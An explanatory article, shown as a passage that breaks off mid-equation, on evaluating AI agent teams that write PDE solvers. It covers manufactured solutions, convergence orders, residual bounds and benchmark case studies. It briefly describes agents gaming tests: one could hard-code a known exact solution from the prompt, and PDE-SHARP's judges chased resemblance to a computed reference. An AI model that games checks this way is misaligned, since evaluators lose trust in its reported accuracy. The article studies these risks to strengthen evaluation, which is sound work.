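# How to tell whether teams of AI agents solve scientific computing problems correctly and reliably

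## What agent teams do in scientific computing, and what counts as a correct result

Scientific computing is the use of computers to solve mathematical problems from science and engineering. Most of these problems are differential equations, whose solutions can seldom be written as formulas. The work used to require a specialist to choose a numerical method, program it and judge the output. Since 2023, researchers have handed growing parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, writing and running code, reading the results and deciding on the next step. An agent team is several agents working on one task in separate roles, such as planner, coder and critic. The user describes a problem in words or equations, and the team returns a program, a computed solution and usually a statement of how accurate the solution is.

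A program can run to the end and print a smooth, plausible temperature curve even though it solved the problem badly or solved a different problem. A run that gives a wrong result without an error message is a silent failure, and such failures cause most of the difficulty in judging agent teams.

### Heat in a bar

Take a thin metal bar with both ends in ice water and a hot middle. A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. For the temperature $u$ at position $x$ and time $t$, the heat equation is

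$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

The left side is how fast the temperature changes at a point. The right side is the diffusivity $\alpha$, a property of the metal, times a measure of how far the point's temperature is below the average of its immediate neighbours. The equation is a partial differential equation, or PDE, because it has derivatives in both space and time. A complete problem also needs an initial condition (the temperature along the bar at the start) and boundary conditions (here, zero degrees at both ends).

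A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so the programmer marks off points along the bar at a spacing $\Delta x$, which form the grid or mesh, and cuts time into steps of length $\Delta t$. Discretization replaces the derivatives with arithmetic on the grid values. The simplest version is

$$u_i^{n+1} = u_i^n + \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}\left(u_{i+1}^n - 2u_i^n + u_{i-1}^n\right),$$

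where $i$ counts grid points and $n$ counts time steps. A numerical solver is a program that applies such a rule over and over. This one is a finite-difference method. Finite-element methods instead piece the solution together from simple functions on small elements, finite-volume methods track what flows in and out of each cell, and spectral methods add up smooth waves that span the whole domain.

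If the bar's length and diffusivity are both 1 and its starting temperature is $100\sin(\pi x)$, the exact solution is $100\,e^{-\pi^2 t}\sin(\pi x)$, which gives a midpoint temperature of 37.27 degrees at time 0.1. With ten intervals and a time step of 0.004, the rule above gives 36.84 degrees, about 1.2% too low. With twenty intervals and a time step of 0.001, it gives 37.16 degrees, about 0.3% too low. Halving the spacing and quartering the time step cuts the error to about a quarter, as expected from the theory for this scheme.

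### Where a computed answer can go wrong

Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, split the gap between a simulation and nature into four pieces:

$$E_{\text{sim}} = (f_{\text{sim}} - f^{C}_{\text{sim}}) + (f^{C}_{\text{sim}} - f_{\text{model}}) + (f_{\text{model}} - f_{\text{exp}}) + (f_{\text{exp}} - f_{\text{nature}}).$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the computed result, $f^{C}_{\text{sim}}$ is what the same program would give on an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory, $f_{\text{model}}$ is the exact solution of the equations, $f_{\text{exp}}$ is a measurement and $f_{\text{nature}}$ is the true value. From left to right, the brackets are numerical error, algorithm and coding error, model error and measurement error. Because these errors add, they can cancel, so a simulation that matches an experiment may contain a coding error and a model error of opposite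 sign.

In the bar, a computed answer can go wrong in these places:

- The equation. A real bar loses heat through its sides, and the heat equation above leaves that out. Agent teams add a variant of their own, where the user asks for one problem and the program solves another, say with insulated ends in place of cold ones.
- The code. Suppose the coder enters half the correct diffusivity. The program runs cleanly and puts the midpoint near 61 degrees instead of 37. Refining the grid is no help, since the answer only settles more firmly on 61. Roy and Oberkampf warn of the same behaviour in faulty algorithms, which sometimes converge at the proper rate to the wrong solution.
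- The grid. The error of 1.2% above is discretization error, usually the largest numerical error and the hardest to estimate. A climate model, in their example, might use cells 15 km wide and 1 km high, and everything smaller falls between the points. The time step matters too. If $\alpha\,\Delta t/\Delta x^2$ exceeds one half, zigzag errors in the bar can grow at every step until they swamp the solution.
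- The iteration. Many methods produce a large set of simultaneous equations, which the computer solves by successive approximation. Stopping early leaves an iterative error. Roy, in *Verification*, gives the case of flow through a packed bed of spheres: to get the pressure gradient to within 0.01%, the iteration had to continue until what was left over in the equations had shrunk to about a millionth of its initial size.
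- Rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, about 7 in single precision and 14 in double by Roy and Oberkampf's count. This error is usually small.

### Verification, validation and reliability

Engineers sort these errors into failures of verification and failures of validation. Verification checks whether the computer's solution correctly solves the equations, and validation checks whether the equations describe the real system well enough. Roache (1998), crediting Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Roy divides verification into code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program and the algorithm, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in one particular computation. That error can be unacceptably large even in a bug-free program if the grid is too coarse.

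Definitions of code verification differ slightly, in a way that matters for agents. The US National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines it as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. Roy also requires the software to accurately represent the underlying PDEs. An agent that picks an unsuitable algorithm but codes it perfectly meets the Academies' definition but not Roy's. Neither definition clearly covers an agent that misreads the request, and its program will pass tests based on the same misreading.

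Reliability is a property of a system, so no single answer can establish it. A trial is one complete run of a system on one task, from prompt to final submission, and a language model's results vary from trial to trial. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad failures get. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

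Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, built a team with a generator, two inspectors and a debugger, and ran it ten times on each task with each of three models. With two of the models, the team wrote a correct solver for a non-Newtonian fluid every time but failed every time to write a module for new boundary conditions, so it averaged 50% over those two tasks. A team that got each task right half the time would have the same average but be much harder to use, because nobody would know which answers to keep.

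Two measures summarize success over repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k do. If each trial succeeds 75% of the time, independently of the others, Pass@3 is about 98% and Pass^3 about 42%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which works through the 42% case, cautions that such numbers always describe a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, limits and rules.

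### AutoNumerics: one team, step by step

AutoNumerics, a system from the University of Maryland, turns a plain-language description into a working PDE solver. In *AutoNumerics*, Du, Sun and Yang (2026) ran all its agents on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the results describe that combination of model and harness.

A formulator agent first turns the user's description into a specification of the governing equations, the boundary and initial conditions, and the physical parameters. Later agents build on this specification, so a misreading at this stage can affect the rest of the pipeline. A planner then proposes ten candidate schemes, each with a discretization and a time-stepping method, and tries to avoid those that break basic stability rules. One of the paper's baselines, a naive central-difference solver with no stability safeguards, reached a normalised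 error of about $7 \times 10^{12}$ on a simple transport problem. A selector scores the ten candidates and passes on the best five.

The coder writes a program for each of the five. Each program runs first on a coarse grid, where a failed run wastes little computing time, and a critic fixes errors such as bad syntax or mismatched array shapes. Once the program runs, the team moves it to the fine grid, where it treats any failure as numerical instability and adjusts the time step. Du and colleagues allow two retries for writing the code, four on the coarse grid and six on the fine one, with at most 120 seconds per run. If repairs on either grid exceed the limit, the system makes a fresh restart, discarding the program and having the coder write a new one.

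Crashes and blow-ups drive all of that repair work. The bar program with half the diffusivity would go straight through it. The step that might catch such a mistake is the last one, in which the team measures the error of each program that survived. It has three measures, depending on what anyone knows about the true solution:

$$e_{L_2} = \frac{\|u - u^*\|}{\|u^*\| + \epsilon}, \qquad e_{\text{res}} = \frac{\|\mathcal{L}(u) - f\|}{\|f\| + \epsilon}, \qquad e_{\text{impl}} = \frac{\|F(u)\|}{\|F_{\text{ref}}\| + \epsilon}.$$

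The double bars stand for the size of a function over the whole domain (the square root of the integral of its square), and $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ prevents division by zero. When an exact solution $u^*$ exists as a formula, the team uses $e_{L_2}$, the relative distance from it. When none exists, the team uses $e_{\text{res}}$, whose numerator is the residual, what is left over when the computed solution is substituted into the equation. In that measure, $\mathcal{L}$ is the differential operator and $f$ is the source term. The team uses $e_{\text{impl}}$ for solutions known only through a relation $F(u) = 0$ that they satisfy.

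The generated program has to compute its own residual, so a coder that has the equation wrong may repeat the mistake in the check. When an equation has no source term, the printed formula for $e_{\text{res}}$ divides by $10^{-12}$, so the residual of $8 \times 10^{-15}$ that Du and colleagues report for one such equation must have been scaled differently.

That equation describes a pattern drifting across a square without changing shape, and the paper uses it as an example to illustrate the whole pipeline. The selector gave its top score, 90, to a high-resolution spectral scheme, and 85 to a finite-difference scheme. When the programs were run, the finite-difference one diverged, with a residual of about 32,000, and the top-scored scheme had a residual of $1.75 \times 10^{-3}$. The third-ranked scheme, a spectral method with a different time-stepping rule, reached $8 \times 10^{-15}$, and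 the selector chose it. Running the candidates therefore corrected the agents' initial ranking. However, the paper's list of chosen schemes gives the other time-stepping rule for this problem, perhaps because the two entries come from different trials.

Du and colleagues assembled 200 PDEs and report results for 24 that they call representative. Nineteen of these have explicit exact solutions, and the errors on them spread over fifteen orders of magnitude:

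| Relative error against the exact solution | Problems (of 19) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million or better | 9 | Poisson, heat in one dimension, wave |
| between one in a million and one in 100,000 | 2 | Navier–Stokes, reaction–diffusion |
| between one in 100,000 and 1% | 6 | heat in two dimensions, Maxwell |
| above 50% | 2 | biharmonic, five-dimensional Helmholtz |

Du and colleagues report errors of one in a million or less on 11 of the 19 problems. Only nine problems meet that threshold in their problem-by-problem results, while 11 have errors of one in 100,000 or less. The discrepancy is small, and most of these errors would be acceptable in engineering anyway. The two failures had much larger errors. The error was 61% on the biharmonic equation, a fourth-order equation that describes bending plates, and 98% on the Helmholtz equation in five dimensions. A program that returned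 zero everywhere would have had an error of 100%. The results list runtimes for both failures, 89 and 66 seconds, just as they do for the other problems, and the size of the errors is clear only from comparison with the exact solution.

AutoNumerics also beat an earlier code-writing system, CodePDE, on all five problems of CodePDE's own benchmark, with both systems using the same model. The geometric mean of the errors was $9 \times 10^{-9}$ for AutoNumerics and $5 \times 10^{-3}$ for CodePDE. Two results near the limit of machine precision account for much of that ratio, but the advantage over the other three problems is still roughly 600-fold. The results cannot show reliability, because each problem with a reported error has only one figure, with no spread over repeated trials, and the other 176 problems have no error figure. The tests also used only regular domains, and Du and colleagues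 acknowledge that the programs have no formal guarantee of convergence or stability.

### How common this work has become

AutoNumerics is one of many such systems. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) lists 18 that either operate existing simulation software or write solver code. Surveys of working scientists mostly cover AI tools in general, so they give only an upper bound on the use of agents. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collects several of these surveys. In one, 43.2% of more than 6,000 researchers at two German organisations said in 2024 that they used AI to write code. In another, about four in five research software engineers used AI tools at work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI daily. The scientists also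 reported substantial demand for ways to verify its output.

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) collects eight software projects, mostly in the life sciences, in which coding agents did much of the programming. The contributors found that validating code had replaced writing it as the main constraint.

Evaluators can do that checking in four ways. They can run the program on a problem with an exact solution, constructing one if necessary. Where there is no exact solution, they can use tests that need no known answer, such as refining the grid or computing a residual. They can compare the equations in the code with those the user asked for, which is the direct way to catch a misread request. Or they can have the program checked by a separate agent that didn't help write it.

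They disagree about much else, including whether an agent's own report of success should carry any weight. There is no settled view of what a grader should count as a pass, how many trials a claim of reliability needs, or how to report the uncertainty in that claim. The hardest disagreement is over whether a high score on problems with known answers predicts anything about performance on the problems people actually want solved, whose answers are unknown.

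## Testing against exact solutions

The most direct of the four checks is to run the program on a problem whose answer the evaluator already knows. It is the only check that gives the error itself, which is the computed answer minus the known one. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roache, 2002) distinguishes error evaluation, which requires a known solution, from error estimation, which is the best anyone can do for a new calculation. For the metal bar, comparing the computed answer with the formula showed both the small error from the grid and the large one from the halved diffusivity.

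However, exact solutions are scarce, and most are for problems with simple shapes and constant material properties. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020), which deals with gas flows hot enough to react chemically, notes that the available solutions cover only a small part of the problems its code must handle. A program could reproduce every textbook solution and still have a bug in a term that the textbook problems leave out.

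### Manufactured solutions

The method of manufactured solutions gets around the shortage by working backwards. The evaluator starts from a formula and finds the problem that it solves. Take a bar whose conductivity rises along its length as $k(x) = 1 + x$. Its steady temperature obeys $-(k u')' = f$, where $f$ is the heat source and a prime stands for the derivative in $x$. The procedure then runs as follows:

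1. Choose a formula for the answer, say $u = e^x$.
2. Put it into the left side of the equation. Here $k u' = (1+x)e^x$, so the source has to be $f = -(2+x)e^x$.
3. Read the boundary values off the formula: $1$ at the left end and $e$ at the right.
4. Give the program $k$, $f$ and the boundary values as if they were an ordinary problem.
5. Run it on several grids, each finer than the last by the same factor, and measure the distance from $e^x$ on each.
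6. Compare the rate at which the error shrinks with the rate that theory predicts for the scheme.

This bar works as a test even though it is unrealistic, with a negative source draining heat along its whole length. The program goes through the same steps whether or not the problem is realistic. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which applies the method to a toolkit for simulating plasmas, calls code verification "a purely mathematical exercise".

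The hypersonic-flow paper calls for smooth functions whose derivatives are generally nonzero, because the error depends on those derivatives. A formula such as $x(1-x)$ is too simple for testing central differences, which reproduce it exactly on any grid, so there is no convergence rate to measure. If the formula is zero at both ends, a program that ignores the boundary values and always uses zero can still pass the test. The exponential avoids both problems.

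Step 6 is the core of the method. On a fine enough grid, the error of a scheme behaves like $E(h) \approx C h^p$, where $h$ is the grid spacing, $C$ depends on the solution, and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Refining the grid by a factor $r$ divides the error by $r^p$, so two runs give the observed order of accuracy:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\ln\big(E(h)/E(h/r)\big)}{\ln r}.$$

With $r = 2$, each refinement should cut a second-order scheme's error to a quarter. Salari and Knupp, in a Sandia National Laboratories report with the same title as Roache's article, state that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also ran blind tests to show which mistakes it exposes and which it misses. Roache makes the stronger claim that manufactured solutions, combined with systematic refinement, have a "theorem-like quality". The BOUT++ paper and *A hybrid discrete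 exterior calculus and finite difference method for anelastic convection* (2023) both describe the order test as the most rigorous available. The second paper tests a code for convection in spherical shells, and the observed order was close to the expected 2 for both velocity and entropy.

### A coefficient that is 1% wrong

A small example shows why the refinement is necessary. Suppose an agent team has to solve $-u'' = f$ between 0 and 1, with $u = 0$ at both ends and $f = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$. The exact solution is $\sin(\pi x)$. A standard central-difference program solves

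$$-\frac{U_{i+1} - 2U_i + U_{i-1}}{h^2} = f(x_i).$$

Because $\sin(\pi(x+h)) + \sin(\pi(x-h)) = 2\cos(\pi h)\sin(\pi x)$, a sine wave of the right height satisfies these equations exactly, and the computed solution is

$$U_i = \left(\frac{\pi h/2}{\sin(\pi h/2)}\right)^2 \sin(\pi x_i).$$

The factor in front is slightly more than 1, so the program overshoots by the same percentage at every point. Now suppose the coder multiplies the second derivative by 1.01 by mistake. Every computed value comes out divided by 1.01. The relative errors, with observed orders calculated before rounding, are:

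| Spacing $h$ | Correct program: error | Observed order | Faulty program: error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.83% | | 0.17% | |
| 1/20 | 0.21% | 2.01 | 0.79% | −2.19 |
| 1/40 | 0.05% | 2.00 | 0.94% | −0.26 |

On the coarsest grid, the faulty program is nearly five times as accurate as the correct one because the overshoot from the grid and the undershoot from the wrong coefficient largely cancel. With nine intervals instead of ten, the error would be only 0.02%. Refining the grid reduces the overshoot, so the error climbs towards the 0.99% caused by the wrong coefficient, which further refinement can't remove. An evaluator who accepted any error under 1% would pass the faulty program on all three grids.

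Refinement without the known answer would have missed the mistake, just as it missed the halved diffusivity in the metal bar.

The order test can also miss errors. If the coder mistakenly multiplied $u''$ by $1 + h^2$, the program would still converge to the right answer at second order and pass the test, though the error would do little harm on fine grids. In *Rigorous Code Verification*, Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan say that people have historically treated the order test as the most rigorous of all, but they propose using an additional tool alongside it.

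The choice of formula can also distort the result. *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020), on an equation for pattern formation, reports that a second-order scheme had an observed order of about 2 in one test and about 4 in another, where the discretization errors happened to cancel. An observed order higher than expected is therefore a reason to try a second formula.

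### MOOSEnger's ten manufactured problems

Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI agents in *MOOSEnger*. MOOSE is a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory whose users describe a problem in a structured input file. MOOSEnger is a harness that has a single language model write these files. It looks up documentation, checks each file's syntax and cross-references, runs the simulation and returns any errors to the model to fix.

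Their larger test used 200 prompts, 25 in each of eight families of problems, and measured only whether the resulting file ran without an error code:

| Model | Alone | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 200 | 153 of 200 (76.5%) |

The harness makes a great difference to whether files run, but a file that runs can still be wrong. Li, Miller and colleagues therefore added ten problems with manufactured solutions on a unit square, including diffusion, heat conduction, elasticity, flow through porous rock and incompressible fluid flow. The researchers derived the source terms beforehand with symbolic algebra software and put them in the prompt, along with the equation, the constants, the boundary conditions, the exact solution and the block of the input file that measures the error. The agent had to choose its own mesh, but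 its task was mostly to translate the information in the prompt into a working file.

Each file received two separate scores. For the numerical score, the simulation had to finish without an error code, and each variable had to lie close enough to the exact solution:

$$E_{L^2} = \sqrt{\int_\Omega (\phi_h - \phi^*)^2\,d\Omega} \;\le\; 0.1,$$

where $\phi_h$ is the computed solution, $\phi^*$ the manufactured one and $\Omega$ the square. For the other score, which they call semantic alignment, a language-model judge compared the file with the prompt. It looked at the physical formulation, the domain, the specified constants and conditions, and the choice of MOOSE components, and it was deliberately lenient about output settings.

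Li, Miller and colleagues ran these ten problems only with Gemma 4 31B inside the harness, so there is no score for the model alone. All ten files passed on alignment and eight passed on accuracy. One failure was a diffusion problem that specified only the heat flow through the edges, which determines the temperature only up to a constant, so the prompt also specified the average temperature. The file included that constraint but configured it incorrectly, and the solver stopped without converging after 50 iterations. The other failure was a fluid-flow problem, where the file had function names in places where MOOSE requires numbers. The judge passed both files, so a language model can judge that a file matches the requested problem even when the file doesn't work.

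All eight files that ran also met the accuracy criterion, with errors between $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$. Comparing them with the exact solutions therefore found no failures beyond those the error codes had already caught. This is evidence that the files are accurate, but the criterion is also loose. In the simplest problem, the manufactured solution is $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$, whose size in the measure used for the error is 0.5, so the limit of 0.1 allows an error of 20%. A file with a diffusion coefficient 20% too high would pass. In the diffusion problem that failed, the solution averages 2, so the same limit would have allowed an error of only about 5%.

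The measured errors are more convincing than the pass rate. On the simplest problem the error was $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about 0.03% of the solution's size, so a wrong coefficient is unlikely unless two errors cancelled. Refining the mesh would settle that question, but Li, Miller and colleagues used a single mesh for each problem. They acknowledge that this was not a convergence study and plan to add sequences of refined meshes.

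### When the test repeats the code's mistake

A manufactured solution tests the program against the equation used to derive the source term. If an agent derives the source term from the wrong equation and solves that equation correctly, its program will pass the test. Suppose the agent in the earlier example mistakenly uses the equation $-1.01u'' = f$. It will derive the source $1.01\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, its program will give errors of 0.83%, 0.21% and 0.05%, and the observed order will be 2.

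This risk grows when one system writes both the program and the tests, as happened with spectroxide, a code that calculates small distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of its roughly 12,000 lines of Rust, its Python interface and more than 950 automated tests under physicists' supervision. The agent worked from the published literature because no open-source code for the full problem existed. The verification included manufactured solutions, convergence tests and comparisons with analytic limits and published results.

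Even so, the physicists caught bugs that the full automated test suite had missed. Baker and colleagues mention incorrect dimensional prefactors and near-cancellation errors. A wrong prefactor is the same kind of mistake as the 1.01 above, and a test derived from the same misreading will not find it. Near-cancellation matters because the distortions are at least about 100,000 times smaller than the background radiation, so small errors in large, nearly equal terms can swamp the result. A manufactured solution of ordinary size might never trigger this problem.

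Evaluators can also check whether an agent's tests catch mistakes. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to write both finite-element functions and the tests for them, some of which check agreement with analytical solutions. A set of tests counted as good only if it passed a correct program and failed a collection of programs with known mistakes. GPT-5 did best at this, with an average joint success rate of 73.8%. The models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but the design is worth copying. An evaluator can plant a 1% error in a coefficient in a minute and see immediately whether an agent's test detects it.

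These tests do not show whether the equations describe the real system. For example, they would not reveal that a model ignores the heat a real bar loses through its sides. The BOUT++ paper states that code verification does not test whether a model can explain experimental observations.

### Shocks, corners and copied formulas

Manufactured solutions must be smooth, which excludes some of the hardest problems. In a shock, pressure or density changes abruptly. Many schemes switch to a more cautious rule near such a jump to avoid false oscillations, and a smooth test may never trigger that part of the program. *PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) classifies two of five problems widely used to compare code-writing systems as shock-forming.

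A few standard problems with shocks have exact solutions, and evaluators can add them to the smooth ones. The order test is less discriminating on these problems, because a correct second-order program typically converges at about first order or slower once the solution contains a jump. A correct program also converges more slowly than its nominal order on an L-shaped plate, where the temperature gradient can become infinite at the inner corner. Smooth formulas favour spectral methods, whose errors on smooth waves can fall to rounding level on modest grids, so an error of $10^{-13}$ on a sine wave is little evidence that a team can handle shocks such as those in an explosion.

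Another weakness is that an agent, unlike a conventional program, can write code that returns the exact solution if it has seen the formula. MOOSEnger's prompts contain the exact solution, and the agent's own file controls the simulation that produces the error figure. Nothing suggests that Gemma returned the formula this way, but the design depends on the alignment judge to catch it by checking the file for the requested physics.

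Withholding the formula for the exact solution gives limited protection, because an agent can sometimes infer it from the source term. For example, a source of $\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$ suggests the solution $\sin(\pi x)$. Refining the grid can partly detect a copied formula, since its errors stay at rounding level on every grid and show no order of accuracy. But a legitimate spectral method can produce the same pattern. It is safer to require a program that accepts any source term and boundary values, and to choose the exact solution after the agent has submitted the program.

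Sometimes, though, the formula is a good answer. The drifting pattern in the AutoNumerics example obeys the advection equation, whose exact solution is the starting pattern shifted in space. A team that notices this and codes the shift has solved the problem well, but its score depends on where the evaluator's reference solution came from.

### When the reference is itself a computation

Many benchmarks compare agents' results with other computed results because no formula is available. *CAE-Bench* (2026) uses analytical solutions for eight of its ten basic two-dimensional steady-flow cases, but uses results from existing simulation software for the other two and for the basic three-dimensional cases. Computed references can be very accurate, but the documentation for Nalu, a fluid-dynamics code, says that comparing codes is not rigorous verification, because the other code also has discretization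 and iteration errors.

A short inequality shows what such a comparison can establish. Let $u$ be the agent's result, $u_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $u^*$ the exact solution. Then

$$\Big|\,\|u - u^*\| - \|u_{\text{ref}} - u^*\|\,\Big| \;\le\; \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|.$$

The right side is the score. If it is tiny, the agent's true error is almost the same as the reference's true error, but the score doesn't measure how large those errors are. Suppose an evaluator uses the correct program's result at $h = 1/10$ as the reference for the sine problem. Another program with the same scheme and grid will agree with it to rounding error, though both are 0.83% off. A perfect solver would get a score of 0.82% and look far worse.

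Something close to this happened with PDE-SHARP, a system in which three language-model judges select and revise candidate programs. On the advection problem the system began, sensibly, with the analytical solution. The reference data came from a finite-volume computation, and the score stuck at an error of about $10^{-3}$. The judges then abandoned the analytical approach for a second-order finite-volume scheme, which matched the data better. With the model DeepSeek-R1, the final error was $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Fazliani and Udell present this as successful adaptation to the data, and as a way to improve a score it was. But the judges were rewarding resemblance to another approximation. (The analytical version also involved some discretization, so part of the original $10^{-3}$ may have been its own error.)

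The same benchmark lies behind AutoNumerics' most striking figures. It comes from Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025), in *CodePDE*, who tested 16 language models on five problems and also scored solvers that they had written by hand. For advection, their hand-written solver shifts the starting pattern exactly and interpolates between grid points. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous rock, it uses a standard five-point finite-difference scheme. These are the errors against the benchmark's reference data:

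| | Advection | Darcy flow |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written solver | $1.03 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.80 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Most common result among the 16 models, after refinement of the code | $9.74 \times 10^{-4}$ (10 models) | $4.80 \times 10^{-3}$ (8 models) |
| AutoNumerics | $4.18 \times 10^{-14}$ | $4.84 \times 10^{-13}$ |

When ten models have the same error to three digits, they have most likely found essentially the same solution, and the shared error is probably that solution's distance from the reference. AutoNumerics' errors are about ten orders of magnitude smaller on both problems.

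Such a figure cannot measure true accuracy on the Darcy problem, because the reference solutions are themselves numerical approximations. CodePDE's datasets come from two collections, and both contain computed Darcy solutions. Its Darcy data probably come from *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020), because CodePDE quotes that paper's Darcy error of 0.0098 for the neural operator. In that dataset, the permeability is 12 in some patches of the square and 3 in the rest. The researchers computed the solutions with a second-order finite-difference scheme on a 421 by 421 grid, then subsampled them to get coarser versions. *Choose a Transformer* (2021), which used data of the same kind, describes its targets as finite-difference approximations on a very fine grid.

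The other collection, *PDEBENCH* (2022), obtained its Darcy solutions by stepping a time-dependent equation forward until it reached a steady state. CAE-Bench needed a steady solution but found only states at finite times in the PDEBENCH data, so it recomputed the solution.

On a grid of 421 points a side, with a spacing of 1/420, a second-order scheme typically has a relative error of a few parts in a million, even for a smooth solution. This solution's slope jumps wherever the permeability does, and finite differences usually lose accuracy at such places. The reference solution's error is therefore probably at least a million times larger than the $5 \times 10^{-13}$ that AutoNumerics reports. The reference is still accurate enough for its original purpose of training neural networks, whose errors are around 1%.

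Du and colleagues do not explain how they produced the reference for their Darcy result. If they used either dataset, agreement to rounding error would mean that AutoNumerics had reproduced the same discretization on the same grid, including its errors. They may instead have used a new version of the problem with a known exact solution, or computed a reference with a scheme like the one under test. Their problems appear to differ from CodePDE's, since they describe the reaction–diffusion and compressible-flow problems as two-dimensional, while CodePDE poses both in one dimension. The advection result also suggests a difference, because a solver exact to 13 digits should have differed from CodePDE's data by about 0.1%.

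Du and colleagues copied the CodePDE figures in their comparison from Li, Marwah and colleagues, so the two systems may well have been tested on different problems or against different references. AutoNumerics' apparent win on all five problems is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate. This doubt does not apply to the 19 problems that Du and colleagues scored against explicit formulas.

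An evaluator can create a Darcy flow problem with an exact answer by choosing the solution first and deriving the problem from it. One of MOOSEnger's ten problems used such a manufactured solution, and the agent's file had an error of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. That is more than 300 million times AutoNumerics' figure, but it is measured against the true solution.

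## Checking a result when no exact solution is known

People want agent teams mainly for problems that nobody has solved, so there is no exact solution to compare the result with. A manufactured solution helps only partly, because it tests the program on a different problem and doesn't show whether the actual run used a fine enough grid or enough iterations. Numerical analysts have always faced this difficulty, and they have tests that work on the actual result. An evaluator can substitute the computed solution into the equation and measure how closely it satisfies it, or run the program on several grids and see whether the results converge. The evaluator can also check whether the computed solution obeys the conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits that the true solution must obey.

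The strongest of these tests guarantee that the error is no larger than a calculated limit. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) calculate such limits for neural operators, which are networks trained to map a problem's data directly to its solution, in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*. The limits hold at every point of the domain, and calculating them doesn't require the true solution.

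### From the residual to the error

Write a linear problem as $\mathcal{L}u = f$, and let $\hat u$ be the computed solution, with the correct boundary values. Its residual is $r = \mathcal{L}\hat u - f$. Because $\mathcal{L}u = f$, the error $e = \hat u - u$ satisfies $\mathcal{L}e = r$. In other words, the error solves the original equation with the residual as its source. This gives the bound that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers*, state for linear problems:

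$$\|\hat u - u\| \;\le\; \|\mathcal{L}^{-1}\|\,\|\mathcal{L}\hat u - f\|.$$

The factor $\|\mathcal{L}^{-1}\|$ is the stability constant, the largest error that a residual of size 1 can cause. For $-u'' = f$ on a bar of length $\ell$, a residual of size $\varepsilon$ causes the largest error when it equals $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The error is then $\varepsilon x(\ell - x)/2$, which peaks in the middle at $\varepsilon\ell^2/8$. Hsiang and colleagues bound the error using the stability constant and add the largest error in the boundary values. On a bar of length 1 with exact boundary values, a residual that never exceeds 0.008 guarantees an error of at most 0.001.

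The residual can also expose a wrong coefficient, which grid refinement alone cannot, but only if the evaluator computes it from the requested equation. A program with a faulty operator satisfies its own equations, so a residual computed with that operator can be zero. This is a risk with AutoNumerics, which computes its own residuals. Even when the code is correct, reusing the solver's finite-difference formula on the same grid tests only whether the iteration finished, because a finished solution satisfies those equations to rounding error however coarse the grid is. The evaluator needs a separate and preferably more accurate way to compute the derivatives.

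The measured residual also depends on where the evaluator checks it. Suppose a neural network returns $\sin(\pi x) + \sin(10\pi x)$ for a problem whose solution is $\sin(\pi x)$, and the evaluator checks $-u'' = f$ at $x = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$. The extra wave and its second derivative are both zero at all nine points, so the measured residual is exactly zero even though the error is 100%. Hsiang and colleagues avoid this problem by also bounding the residual between the grid points.

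A residual also needs a scale. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, measure the fit of a computed solution on a grid by

$$r_h(u) = \frac{\|\mathcal{L}_h u - f\|}{\|\mathcal{L}_h u\| + \|f\| + 10^{-12}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the operator with its derivatives replaced by grid differences. If the equation has no source, $f$ is zero and the ratio is close to 1 for almost any imperfect solution, good or bad. Their check for a radial wave equation has a better denominator, the sum of the sizes of the separate terms. For the heat equation, that would be $\|u_t\| + \|\alpha u_{xx}\|$. The bar program with half the diffusivity would then have a relative residual of one third, which is hard to overlook.

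### A tiny residual and a 100% error

The stability constant can be very large, and then, as Hsiang and colleagues warn, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. Take

$$-u'' - 9.86\,u = f \quad\text{on } (0,1), \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0,$$

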